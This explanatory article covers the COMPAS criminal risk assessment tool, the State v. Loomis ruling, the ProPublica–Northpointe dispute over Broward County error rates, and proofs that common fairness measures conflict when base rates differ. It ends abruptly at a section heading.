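# COMPAS, conflicting measures of fairness, and the ranking of debiasing methods

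## What COMPAS is and how a risk score is checked for fairness

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is commercial software that courts, jails and corrections agencies in the United States use to estimate a person's risk of a new arrest and identify what treatment or support they may need. It is one of many risk assessment instruments, which are structured tools for estimating how likely someone is to have a new arrest or miss court. COMPAS risk scores run from 1 to 10. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, has traded as equivant since 2017. The software became widely known through *Machine Bias*, a ProPublica investigation in which Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported that its errors differed between black and white defendants in one Florida county. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

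Tim Brennan, a statistics professor, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Michigan, founded Northpointe in 1989. Brennan told Angwin and colleagues that he wanted to improve on the Level of Service Inventory, a leading Canadian instrument, with a tool that covered the major theories of why people commit crimes, which is why the questionnaire is so broad. The company, now equivant, dates the original version to 1996 in *Behind-the-Scenes*, an article introducing the newer COMPAS-R Core.

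### What goes into the score

The full questionnaire has 137 items, none of which is about race. Defendants answer some of them, and staff fill in others from criminal records. The items cover topics such as whether a parent ever went to prison, how many of the person's friends take drugs illegally, and how often the person got into fights at school. For some items, defendants agree or disagree with a statement, such as "A hungry person has a right to steal".

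Not all of the 137 answers feed the risk score, though journalists and researchers have often written as if they did. When an article in *Science Advances* described the tool that way in January 2018, the company, equivant, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk assessment "has six inputs only" and that most of the 137 items are needs factors, which are not used in the prediction. Severson (2026) repeats the mistake in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a draft evaluation for a jail in New Mexico, which describes COMPAS as turning 137 questions into risk classifications but lists only five inputs for one of the risk scales.

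A COMPAS report contains both needs scales and risk scales, which makes the two easy to confuse. The needs scales cover matters such as substance abuse, social isolation and unstable housing, and they help staff choose a treatment programme. Separate risk scales predict misconduct before trial, general recidivism (any new offence) and violent recidivism. According to the Center for Court Innovation's *COMPAS Validation Study* (2016), the general recidivism score draws mainly on criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and juvenile delinquency. The violent recidivism score draws mainly on history of violence, history of non-compliance, vocational and educational problems, age at intake and age at first arrest. A single input can combine several answers, as the "vocational and educational problems" scale does, so six inputs can rest on more than six questionnaire items, though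 far fewer than 137.

The company publishes which variables enter each risk scale but keeps their weights secret. An outsider can therefore check whether the facts about a person are right but cannot recompute the score. The choice of inputs also produces some scores that people would not expect from the names of the scales. Wisconsin's corrections department warned its staff that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a record of failing under supervision will score medium or high on the violence scale, even with no violent offence on record.

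### What a score from 1 to 10 means

The software combines the weighted inputs into a raw score and compares it with the scores of a norm group, a reference sample of people who have taken the same assessment. A score of 1 places someone in the lowest tenth of that sample and a score of 10 in the highest. Because the score is a rank, an 8 does not mean an 80 per cent chance of a new arrest. Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) sets the cut points for the failure-to-appear scale at 1–4 for low risk, 5–7 for medium and 8–10 for high. Severson gives the same bands as typical across the scales and adds that jurisdictions can set different cut points.

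Such ranks can order people by risk as intended. The New York State Division of Criminal Justice Services followed 16,303 people who began probation outside New York City in 2009. About a tenth of them received each score from 1 to 10, and the rate of new arrests rose with every step up the scale. But a rank applies in a new place only to the extent that the people there resemble the reference sample. Stanford Law School (2019) traces one pretrial scale to 2,831 felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan. A score of 7 on such a scale could correspond to quite a different rearrest rate in Florida, which only a local study would show.

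### Where agencies use it

The *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019), published by the company equivant, describes a suite with modules for pretrial services, jails, probation, prisons and parole. COMPAS has been used in most of these settings. In Broward County, Florida, the scores informed bond amounts, the money a defendant must put up to go free before trial. Wisconsin's corrections department launched COMPAS statewide in 2012 and attached the results to the presentence report, a confidential background document that a judge reads before sentencing. By 2010, New York had extended it to probation departments across the state, except in New York City. State regulations also require New York's parole board to consider risk and needs scores. In *Green v. Towns* (2024), a prisoner asked the New York Supreme Court to make the board either release her or name each COMPAS scale it was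 departing from, with an individual reason.

The most detailed account of current use comes from California. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists COMPAS among six high-risk systems in use at state agencies. The prison department described it as a needs assessment, in which a high result for substance abuse, for example, leads to a referral to a treatment programme. To assess risk, the department relies mainly on the California Static Risk Assessment, which uses age, gender and criminal record to predict a felony arrest within three years of release to parole. But the department also described using COMPAS to identify high-risk people for closer parole supervision. Johnson wrote in *California Admits Using High-Risk AI*, a report for the news outlet CalMatters, that the prisons had assigned recidivism scores with COMPAS for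 at least a decade. A year earlier, state officials had reported no high-risk systems at all, which is a reason to treat any official list of users as a minimum.

Staff at the Bernalillo County jail in New Mexico use COMPAS within 72 hours of admission to set a prisoner's custody level, so Severson tested it against misconduct inside the jail rather than new arrests after release. In *Risk Assessment Study*, a review for Nebraska's prison department, Welch (2025) calls COMPAS widely used in probation, parole and sentencing, although Nebraska's agencies have chosen two other tools. COMPAS includes several scales, which different officials use for different decisions, so a finding about pretrial scores in Florida does not necessarily apply to treatment referrals in California.

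### *State v. Loomis*

The leading court decision on COMPAS concerns the sentencing of Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also alleged that he was involved in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His presentence report showed high risk on all three COMPAS risk scales, and the trial judge cited the assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, in ruling out probation. The judge sentenced him to six years of confinement followed by five of supervision. Loomis argued that the use of the score violated his right to due process because the method was a trade secret, the prediction was based on group data, and the calculation took gender into account.

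In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores within limits. A judge may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. Nor may a score be the deciding factor in whether a person can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must give independent reasons for the sentence. The presentence report must also carry written cautions, including that the weights are secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not particular high-risk individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge had said it would have been the same without the score. The United States Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

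The court's distinction is a thin one, because a judge who concludes that someone cannot safely be supervised in the community has usually also decided on prison. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections stated the intended rule more bluntly in training slides titled *COMPAS*, which list "In/Out Decision Tool" among the things that COMPAS is not. The ruling also left racial fairness unresolved. Loomis had brought no equal protection claim, and the justices said they were in no position to judge the reliability of the studies on either side.

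### One table, four rates

Developers have mostly tested risk scores for how well they rank people. The usual statistic is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen person with a new arrest has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one. A coin flip would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1; equivant cites 0.70 as the increasingly accepted standard in criminal justice. Brennan and two colleagues published a validation study of 2,328 people in 2009. According to Angwin and colleagues, it found the scores 69 per cent accurate for white men and 67 per cent accurate for black men. Those figures are close, but scores can rank people equally well within two groups while one group receives far more of the wrong high-risk labels.

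To see who is misclassified, an analyst has to turn the score into a yes-or-no prediction by choosing a threshold. People who score at or above the threshold are labeled high risk. Each person then falls into one of four cells, based on their label and their outcome. The table shows 100 imaginary people, with a recorded rearrest within two years as the outcome.

| | Rearrested | Not rearrested | Total |
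|---|---|---|---|
| **Labelled high risk** | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| **Labelled low risk** | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Four rates follow from it:

- The base rate is the share of the whole group with the outcome: 50 / 100 = 50 per cent.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without a rearrest who nevertheless have a high-risk label: 10 / 50 = 20 per cent.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of rearrested people who have a low-risk label: 20 / 50 = 40 per cent.
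- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people with a high-risk label who go on to a rearrest: 30 / 40 = 75 per cent.

The ten people in the top row who were not rearrested make up 20 per cent of everyone without a rearrest, which is the FPR, and 25 per cent of everyone with a high-risk label, which is one minus the PPV. Someone who asks how likely the tool is to flag them even if they stay out of trouble needs the FPR. A judge who wants to know how often high-risk labels turn out wrong needs the 25 per cent figure. Much of the argument about COMPAS is about which of these questions matters more.

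The error rates also depend on the threshold. Raising it moves people from the top row to the bottom one, so the FPR can only fall or stay the same, while the FNR can only rise or stay the same. Any error rate reported for COMPAS therefore applies only to a particular threshold and population.

### Measures of fairness between groups

To check a risk score for fairness, an analyst fills in the table separately for each group, say black and white defendants, and compares the results. The standard for passing depends on which numbers the analyst wants to match across groups.

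**Demographic parity** requires the tool to label the same share of each group high risk, whatever their outcomes. In the table that share is 40 per cent. The measure needs no outcome data, so errors in arrest records don't affect it, but it ignores any real difference in outcomes between the groups.

**Error-rate balance**, which computer scientists also call equalized odds, requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. Among people who were not arrested again, each group should have the same share labeled high risk, and among those who were, the same share labeled low risk.

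**Predictive parity** requires an equal positive predictive value (PPV) across groups at a given threshold. Suppose that in a second group of 100 people, the tool labels 20 high risk, and 15 of those 20 are later rearrested. The PPV is again 75 per cent, so predictive parity holds, but demographic parity fails because the tool labels 40 per cent of the first group high risk and 20 per cent of the second.

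**Calibration within groups** applies to the whole scale rather than a single cut-off. It requires that, in every group, x per cent of the people given a risk of x per cent have the outcome. COMPAS gives ranks, not percentages, so analysts usually test a looser version, which requires people with the same score to have the same rearrest rate in each group. Passing that test does not guarantee predictive parity. If most people labelled "high risk" score 10 in one group and 8 in the other, the label will be right more often in the first group, even when each score corresponds to the same rearrest rate in both.

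### Debiasing methods and benchmarks

A debiasing method is an algorithm that reduces a measured gap between groups. It can change the training data, the past records from which a model learns, for instance by giving some records more weight so that group and outcome are no longer correlated. It can also change the training itself. A model normally learns by minimising its prediction error, but the method has it minimise error + λ × gap, where "gap" is the chosen measure of unfairness and λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up to shrink it. Or it can adjust the outputs of a trained model, typically by setting a different threshold for each group. Outsiders can alter COMPAS itself only in this last way, because the company keeps the model's weights secret. Researchers who work with COMPAS data therefore often train new models on the records of people whom the tool has scored.

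Researchers compare such methods on a benchmark, which is a shared dataset with a rule for scoring results. They train each method on part of the records, use it to make predictions for the rest, and rank the methods on accuracy and one or more of the fairness measures above. The Broward County dataset, which ProPublica compiled from the records of people COMPAS scored there in 2013 and 2014, became one of these benchmarks, though its fitness for that purpose is disputed.

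## Two readings of the Broward County scores

ProPublica published *Machine Bias* on 23 May 2016 and put its data online. Northpointe responded in July with a 37-page report by Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan, *COMPAS Risk Scales: Demonstrating Accuracy Equity and Predictive Parity*. In September, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp published a separate re-analysis, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, in the journal *Federal Probation*. All three teams used the same records, but they disagreed about which rates to compute and what would make a score biased.

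### From public records to 7,214 people

The reporters chose Broward County because it is a large jurisdiction that uses COMPAS before trial, and because Florida has strong open-records laws. As they explain in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the sheriff's office supplied the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. They set aside scores from parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people assessed before trial. They then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. Typing errors in names and dates produced some false matches. The reporters checked 400 randomly chosen cases and found that 3.75 per cent were wrong. They used the sheriff's office's racial classifications.

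In this dataset, a rearrest is a new offence that led to a jail booking and took place after the crime for which the person was scored. Traffic tickets, some municipal violations and arrests for missing a court date do not count. The reporters used a two-year window because Northpointe's guide gives that as the period its score predicts. For their main tables, they kept the 7,214 people with two years of information. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) finds that their mistake in applying the two-year cut-off shifts the base rates and predictive values but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates.

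ProPublica set the threshold at 5, so "high risk" in its tables includes everyone whom COMPAS rated medium or high. It chose this threshold because, according to Northpointe's guide, medium and high scores "garner more interest from supervision agencies" than low ones.

### The counts, and the rates each side took from them

These are ProPublica's counts for black and white defendants, who make up 6,150 of the 7,214.

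| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| High risk, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| **Total** | **3,696** | **2,454** |

Every rate in the dispute follows from these eight numbers.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1,901 / 3,696 = 51.4% | 966 / 2,454 = 39.4% |
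| Share labelled high risk | 2,174 / 3,696 = 58.8% | 854 / 2,454 = 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 805 / 1,795 = 44.8% | 349 / 1,488 = 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 532 / 1,901 = 28.0% | 461 / 966 = 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369 / 2,174 = 63.0% | 505 / 854 = 59.1% |

ProPublica's case rests on the false positive and false negative rates. Among people with no rearrest, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. *Machine Bias* gives the rate for black defendants as 44.9 per cent, a result of rounding twice. Among people with a rearrest, white defendants were far more likely to have a low-risk label. The separate scale for violent crime showed the same pattern. Its false positive rates were 38 per cent for black defendants and 18 per cent for white defendants, and its false negative rates were 38 and 63 per cent. That scale also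 predicted poorly for both groups, as only a fifth of the people it flagged had a new arrest for a violent crime.

The reporters added that COMPAS was right about equally often for both races, citing 63 per cent for black defendants and 59 per cent for white ones. Those figures are positive predictive values, so they cover only defendants labelled high-risk. Across high-risk and low-risk labels together, COMPAS was right for 64 per cent of black defendants and 67 per cent of white ones.

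Northpointe evaluates the scores by how often each label turns out wrong, because a judge sees the label before anyone knows the outcome. High-risk labels were wrong for 37 per cent of the black defendants who received them and 41 per cent of the white defendants. Low-risk labels were wrong for 35 and 29 per cent respectively. These gaps of four and six points are small compared with the gaps of about 20 points in ProPublica's rates, and Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan took them to show predictive parity. They also defended the score's "accuracy equity", meaning that it ranks people equally well in both groups. The company's web summary, equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, attributes ProPublica's conclusion to statistics that ignore the difference in base rates.

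Black defendants in Broward had a higher base rate of rearrest, so a score that tracks rearrest will place more of them at the upper end. Some people with high scores will not be rearrested, and the group with more high scores will include more such people. Northpointe therefore described the unequal error rates as a natural result of applying an unbiased rule to groups with different score distributions. The same arithmetic applies to any imperfect score, which usually cannot meet both sides' standards when base rates differ.

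ProPublica conceded in its July reply that different arrest rates would lead to different numbers of high-risk labels, but argued that this was "not the whole story". COMPAS had put 59 per cent of black defendants in the higher-risk group, while 51 per cent had a new arrest. For white defendants, the figures were 35 and 39 per cent. The apparent overprediction for black defendants and underprediction for white defendants depends on where the threshold is set. If only scores of 8 and above count as high risk, the counts in Flores and colleagues' re-analysis put 27 per cent of black defendants and 11 per cent of white defendants in that group. Both figures are well below the groups' rates of new arrest, so COMPAS would seem to underpredict for both groups.

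The same reply misstated ProPublica's main finding. It described 45 per cent of higher-risk black defendants as misclassified, but the 45 per cent is the share of black defendants with no rearrest who were rated higher-risk. Among black defendants rated higher-risk, 37 per cent had no rearrest, a lower share than among white defendants with that rating.

A similar slip occurs in ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, which appeals to the likelihood ratio. This is the true positive rate (one minus the false negative rate) divided by the false positive rate, and it measures how much a high-risk label multiplies the odds of a rearrest. It comes to 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white ones. ProPublica inferred that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with one. But the two groups start from different odds:

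- Black defendants: 1,901 / 1,795 = 1.06, and 1.06 × 1.61 = 1.70, which is a probability of 63 per cent.
- White defendants: 966 / 1,488 = 0.65, and 0.65 × 2.23 = 1.45, which is a probability of 59 per cent.

A high-risk label is therefore more informative about a white defendant than about a black defendant, because it raises the white defendant's odds of a new arrest more. Even so, a black defendant with that label is slightly more likely to be arrested again.

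### Moving the threshold

Northpointe objected that ProPublica had inflated the false positive rate by counting medium scores as high risk. Flores and colleagues made the same complaint and recommended running the analysis at both cut points. They did so on a smaller file of 5,278 black and white defendants, with these results:

| | FPR, black | FPR, white | FNR, black | FNR, white | PPV, black | PPV, white |
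|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk = 5 and above | 42% | 22% | 28% | 50% | 65% | 59% |
| High risk = 8 and above | 14% | 5% | 62% | 80% | 75% | 73% |

Flores and colleagues concluded that following recommended practice gives "a somewhat different pattern of results". The error rates change a good deal, but the racial gap runs in the same direction at both thresholds. ProPublica had found much the same at the higher threshold, with false positive rates of 16 per cent for black defendants and 5 per cent for white defendants, and called the disparity "starker". That is true of the ratio between the rates, which rises from about two to about three, but the difference falls from 20 percentage points to 9 in Flores and colleagues' figures. Whether the higher threshold widens or narrows the racial gap therefore depends on the measure used, though far fewer people of either race are wrongly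 flagged at that threshold.

Flores and colleagues also objected to having any threshold at all. They argued that COMPAS gives probabilities across three bands of risk, and that counting its "errors" makes no more sense than faulting an insurer because a driver in a risky category had no accident. Jeff Larson of ProPublica addressed this point in August 2016, in an exchange with Abe Gong on the code-sharing site GitHub (abegong 2016). Larson said that anyone who uses the score will choose a cut-off, and that people above it will face more consequences. This is a fair defence of using some threshold but a weaker defence of using 5, because ProPublica took that number from the company's guide and not from any record of how Broward's judges treated medium scores.

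### Race, score and rearrest in the regressions

The tables compare whole groups, which differ in age and criminal record. To allow for this, ProPublica ran a logistic regression on 6,172 people. This type of model estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome while holding the others fixed. The outcome was a medium or high score, and the factors were race, gender, age band, number of prior offences, whether the charge was a misdemeanour, and whether the person was later arrested again. Age had the largest effect, and defendants under 25 were about 2.5 times as likely to get a higher score as middle-aged ones. Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than comparable white defendants to get a higher score, and 77 per cent more likely on the violence scale.

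Those percentages are relative to the model's baseline defendant, a white man between 25 and 45 on a felony charge, with no prior offences and no later arrest. His estimated chance of a medium or high score is about 18 per cent. The model's coefficient for black defendants is 0.477, which multiplies the odds of a higher score by 1.61, so a black man who is otherwise the same has a chance of about 26 per cent, which is 45 per cent higher. The same coefficient gives a much smaller relative increase for people whose chance of a higher score is already large.

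Northpointe called this a "reverse" regression, and Flores and colleagues suggested that ProPublica had confused cause and effect by using a later arrest to explain an earlier score. ProPublica replied that it was not trying to predict arrests, only to see whether race was related to the score once other factors were held fixed. That is a legitimate question, but answering it reveals little about bias as either side defined it. Race is not an input to COMPAS, so the coefficient on race must come from inputs that the regression left out, such as education and employment, or measured crudely. The regression shows that black defendants scored higher than white defendants with the same number of priors and in the same age band, but not whether the higher scores overstated their risk.

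Flores and colleagues ran the regression the other way, predicting rearrest from the score. They took their method from the professional standards for educational and psychological tests, under which a test is biased if the same score goes with different outcomes in different groups. With only age, gender and race in the model, black defendants had 45 per cent higher odds of a new arrest. Once the COMPAS score was added, the difference fell to 9 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. Each extra point on the scale raised the odds by about 30 per cent, and an interaction term, which tests whether that increase differs by race, was close to nil. Rearrest rates within each band of risk were also similar:

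| COMPAS band | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low (1–4) | 29% | 35% |
| Medium (5–7) | 53% | 56% |
| High (8–10) | 73% | 75% |

The AUC was 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for black defendants, which supports Northpointe's claim of accuracy equity. On this evidence, COMPAS nearly passes the looser test of calibration. Where it fails, black defendants have slightly more rearrests than white defendants in the same band. If the score exaggerated black defendants' risk, one would expect them to have fewer.

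The result for violent crime is less clear. Flores and colleagues report that race was again insignificant once the score was in the model, but the fit statistics in their table imply a p-value of about 0.02 for adding race. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were none, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Here too, black defendants had more arrests than their scores alone would predict.

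ProPublica had tested something similar with a Cox model, a survival regression that compares how quickly people in different groups have a new arrest. Follow-up ran from the day of the score until a new offence or 1 April 2016, excluding time in custody. This allowed ProPublica to include 10,314 people, some with less than two years of follow-up. High-risk defendants had new arrests at 3.5 times the rate of low-risk defendants, compared with 5.6 times in Northpointe's earlier study. The ratio was 3.61 for white defendants and 2.99 for black defendants, and ProPublica concluded that the score "is performing differently among racial subgroups". The p-value for that difference was 0.057. Flores and colleagues rightly objected that this misses the usual cut-off even in a sample of more than 10,000, where trivial differences easily become significant. The lower ratio for black defendants also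 has an unremarkable explanation. Low-risk black defendants had new arrests at a rate about a third higher than low-risk white defendants, which leaves less room for the high-risk rate to be a large multiple of the low-risk rate.

Gong told Larson that ProPublica and Northpointe were arguing about different things. In statistics, a prediction is biased if it is systematically too high or too low, and unequal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for that. Gong asked whether ProPublica meant that COMPAS was biased in this sense or unfair in some other sense. Larson referred him to the published articles, which do not define "biased". The statistician Andrew Gelman had given ProPublica a clearer formulation for its July reply, saying that a system might be unbiased "from the perspective of the sentencer" but biased from a defendant's perspective.

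### Hispanic defendants in the same data

Neither side had looked closely at Hispanic defendants, for whom COMPAS performs worse on some of the tests that it passes for black and white defendants. Hamilton (2019), in *The Biased Algorithm*, used ProPublica's files to compare Hispanic defendants with everyone else. Among those rated high risk (8 to 10), 57 per cent of Hispanic defendants were rearrested, compared with 75 per cent of the others. Hispanic defendants rated high risk were rearrested hardly more often than those rated medium. The AUC was significantly lower for Hispanic defendants on both the general and the violent scale. The interaction term that Flores and colleagues had found negligible for black defendants was significant for Hispanic defendants (p = 0.015), which means that their chance of rearrest rises less with each extra point on the scale.

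Hamilton concludes that we need not choose between ProPublica's measures and Northpointe's, because COMPAS does worse for Hispanic defendants on both. This is true of positive predictive value and the false negative rate, but not of the false positive rate, the central measure in *Machine Bias*. At the higher threshold, COMPAS flagged only 14 per cent of the Hispanic defendants who were later rearrested, but Hamilton found that it was modestly better at identifying Hispanic defendants who were not rearrested. A high false negative rate also does not obviously harm Hispanic defendants, since it means that more of them were labelled low-risk than their later records would justify. The stronger complaint is that high-risk labels are wrong much more often for Hispanic defendants.

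The samples behind that complaint are small. Responsibly's software tutorial, *Fairness Analysis of COMPAS by ProPublica*, counts 509 Hispanic defendants in the same file, of whom only 47 scored 8 or above. Fifty-seven per cent of 47 is 27 people, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The gap from 75 per cent is larger than that margin, but the more detailed results are less certain. Hamilton reports that no Hispanic defendant with a score of 7 or of 10 on the violent scale had a new violent arrest, which could easily be chance if only a few people had those scores. Hamilton suggests that cultural differences probably explain the weaker predictions, but the dataset does not measure them.

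### Causes of the gap, and its link to detention

The Broward tables show that, at a given threshold, the relationship between COMPAS labels and recorded outcomes differed between groups, but they do not show why. Flores and colleagues are inconsistent on this. They note that racial differences in rearrest reflect both defendants' behaviour and the criminal justice system, and that policing patterns may be biased against poor minorities. Later they attribute the higher scores of black defendants to "true differences in the likelihood of recidivism", which arrest records alone cannot show.

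Some of the gap may come from the choice of inputs. Jabri (2019), in *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, studied Broward defendants from 2013 to 2016 and found that data on their neighbourhoods barely improved predictions but substantially widened the racial gap in false positive rates. A designer could drop such inputs with little loss of accuracy. But the gap is not unique to Northpointe's formula. *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) built a different risk tool and tested it on records of New York City defendants. The tool's overall accuracy was similar across racial and ethnic groups, but it too was more likely to misclassify black defendants as high risk than Hispanic or white ones.

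A false positive in these tables also does not mean that a person was wrongly held in jail, and many such people were free for most of the two years. On average, the defendants in ProPublica's data spent 623 days out of custody. To show that the scores kept people in jail, one would need to know what the judge would have done without the scores. Angwin and colleagues found that defendants with higher scores were detained slightly longer before trial, but cautioned that these defendants may also be poorer and less able to pay a bond. John Hurley, the judge who handled most of the county's pretrial release hearings, told the reporters that he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years.

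One of ProPublica's cases shows how hard it is to tell whether a score affected a judge's decision. Police arrested Sade Jones, a black teenager with no previous arrests, after she and a friend took a child's bicycle and scooter. COMPAS rated Jones medium risk, which ProPublica counts as high risk in its tables. Judge Hurley raised her bond from the recommended $0 to $1,000, and she spent two nights in jail. He could not recall whether the score had influenced him.

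## Proofs that common fairness measures conflict

Northpointe defended COMPAS by arguing that an unbiased rule will naturally produce unequal error rates when groups have different base rates. Within a year, several researchers had formalised this argument. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a theorem about risk scores. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proved a related result about the high-risk and low-risk labels produced by applying a threshold to scores. When base rates differ, both results apply to any imperfect method of prediction, including COMPAS and a judge's own estimates.

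### From the two-by-two table to an identity

Chouldechova's result is based on an equation that holds for every two-by-two table of labels and outcomes. Each table describes a group of N people with base rate p.

1. By the definition of the base rate, pN people have a new arrest and (1 − p)N do not.
2. The tool misses a share of the first group equal to the FNR and catches the rest, so true positives = (1 − FNR) × pN.
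3. A share PPV of the high-risk labels are right and a share 1 − PPV are wrong, so false positives = true positives × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
4. The FPR is the number of false positives divided by (1 − p)N. Putting in the results of steps 2 and 3 and cancelling N gives:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

In the earlier example of 100 imaginary people, p was 50 per cent, the PPV was 75 per cent and the FNR was 40 per cent. The identity gives an FPR of 1 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 20 per cent, the same as the direct count.

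Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have the Broward base rates, 51.4 and 39.4 per cent, and a tool has a PPV of 60 per cent and an FNR of 35 per cent in both.

| | Base rate 51.4% | Base rate 39.4% |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 514 | 394 |
| Of these, labelled high risk (65%) | 334 | 256 |
| All high-risk labels (60% of them right) | 557 | 427 |
| False positives | 223 | 171 |
| People without a new arrest | 486 | 606 |
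| **False positive rate** | **223 / 486 = 46%** | **171 / 606 = 28%** |

The tool identifies the same share of future arrests in each group, and its high-risk labels are equally reliable, but the false positive rates are 18 points apart. The whole difference comes from the factor p / (1 − p), which is 1.06 in the first group and 0.65 in the second. A designer can close the gap only by letting another rate differ. For example, if the PPV stays at 60 per cent and the FPR is set to 35 per cent in both groups, the false negative rate becomes 50 per cent in the first group and 19 per cent in the second.

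There is an exception when high-risk labels are never wrong, but no real risk score comes near this. In that case, the FPR is zero whatever the base rate, and the tool can miss the same share of future arrests in both groups.

The identity shows that some imbalance had to exist in Broward, but it does not explain the size of that imbalance. In the table above, all of the imbalance falls on the false positive rate. COMPAS had gaps of about 20 percentage points in both error rates because it applied one cut-off to two groups with different scores, which raises the false positive rate of the higher-scoring group and lowers its false negative rate. Different cut-offs for the two groups could have made either gap smaller, but would have worsened some other measure.

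Chouldechova also calculated how such a gap affects penalties under a simple rule that gives the maximum penalty to everyone labeled high-risk and the minimum to everyone else. Among people with no new arrest, the two groups' average penalties then differ by the FPR gap times the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. With the rates in the table and penalties 12 months apart, the averages differ by about two months. The calculation does not apply to agencies that use high scores to offer help.

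### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg and colleagues consider a tool that sorts people into bins and gives each bin a score, meant as the probability of the outcome. The tool may use any information, including group membership, and may even assign people to bins partly at random. They state three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups.** In each bin, and in each group separately, the share of people with the outcome equals the bin's score.
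- **Balance for the negative class.** People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that all three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

The proof needs little more than addition. Calibration means that the scores in a bin add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome. Across all bins, a group's scores therefore add up to pN. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. The group's total score is then also (1 − p)N × x + pN × y. Setting the two totals equal and dividing by N gives (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to:

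x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, so does p / (1 − p), and the equation can hold in both groups only if 1 − y is zero, which makes x zero as well. Prediction is then perfect, with a score of 1 for everyone with the outcome and 0 for everyone else. With the Broward base rates, if a calibrated score averages 60 per cent among people with a new arrest in both groups, it must average 42 per cent among people without a new arrest in one group and 26 per cent in the other.

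Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions together but do not guarantee it. Giving everyone the base rate as their score always meets them in that case, but such a score is useless in practice.

Both results depend on the odds p / (1 − p). Chouldechova's compares error rates for labels at one threshold, and it assumes only that high-risk labels are equally reliable across groups. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues compares average scores over the whole scale. A calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a given threshold, so a tool may fall under one result and not the other. The theorem also covers labels, as a special case with two bins. Calibration then requires low-risk labels to be equally reliable too, and this stricter premise removes the exception for high-risk labels that are never wrong.

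COMPAS gives ranks rather than probabilities, but an analyst can replace each rank with the rearrest rate of the people who receive it, and the theorem applies to those rates.

### What the proofs rule out

Demographic parity conflicts with the other measures as well. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give a short proof for error-rate balance. The share of a group labelled high risk is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where TPR is the true positive rate, or 1 − FNR. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR, the difference between their shares is therefore:

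(difference in base rates) × (TPR − FPR)

Demographic parity requires the same share of each group to be labelled high-risk. A tool that also has the same true and false positive rates in each group can meet this requirement only if the groups' base rates are equal or if people with and without the outcome are equally likely to be labelled high-risk. In the second case, the tool predicts no better than chance.

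Demographic parity and calibration conflict even more directly. A calibrated score averages out to the base rate in each group, so groups with different base rates cannot have the same distribution of scores. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, state all three conflicts in a single theorem:

| Pair of measures, applied to a whole score | Both can hold with unequal base rates only if |
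|---|---|
| Error-rate balance and calibration | prediction is perfect |
| Demographic parity and error-rate balance | the score has no predictive value |
| Demographic parity and calibration | no score can do it |

The result in the last row does not extend to predictive parity at a single threshold. A tool could label 40 per cent of each group high risk, and 60 per cent of those labels could be correct in both groups. With the Broward base rates, 46 per cent of its low-risk labels would then be wrong in one group and 26 per cent in the other.

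No debiasing method can therefore come out best on every measure when base rates differ, so a ranking of methods depends on the measure used. More data or a better algorithm helps only by bringing predictions closer to perfect. Choosing which measure to relax is a moral and legal question that the proofs cannot settle. The proofs also take outcomes as recorded. If recorded arrests misstate how often each group reoffends, the measures still conflict on those records, but the true base rates could be closer together or further apart.

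The debate is also older than COMPAS. Matsui Smola and Smola point out that researchers proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test in the 1960s and 1970s and showed that the definitions could not all hold at once.

### Keeping calibration and equalizing one error

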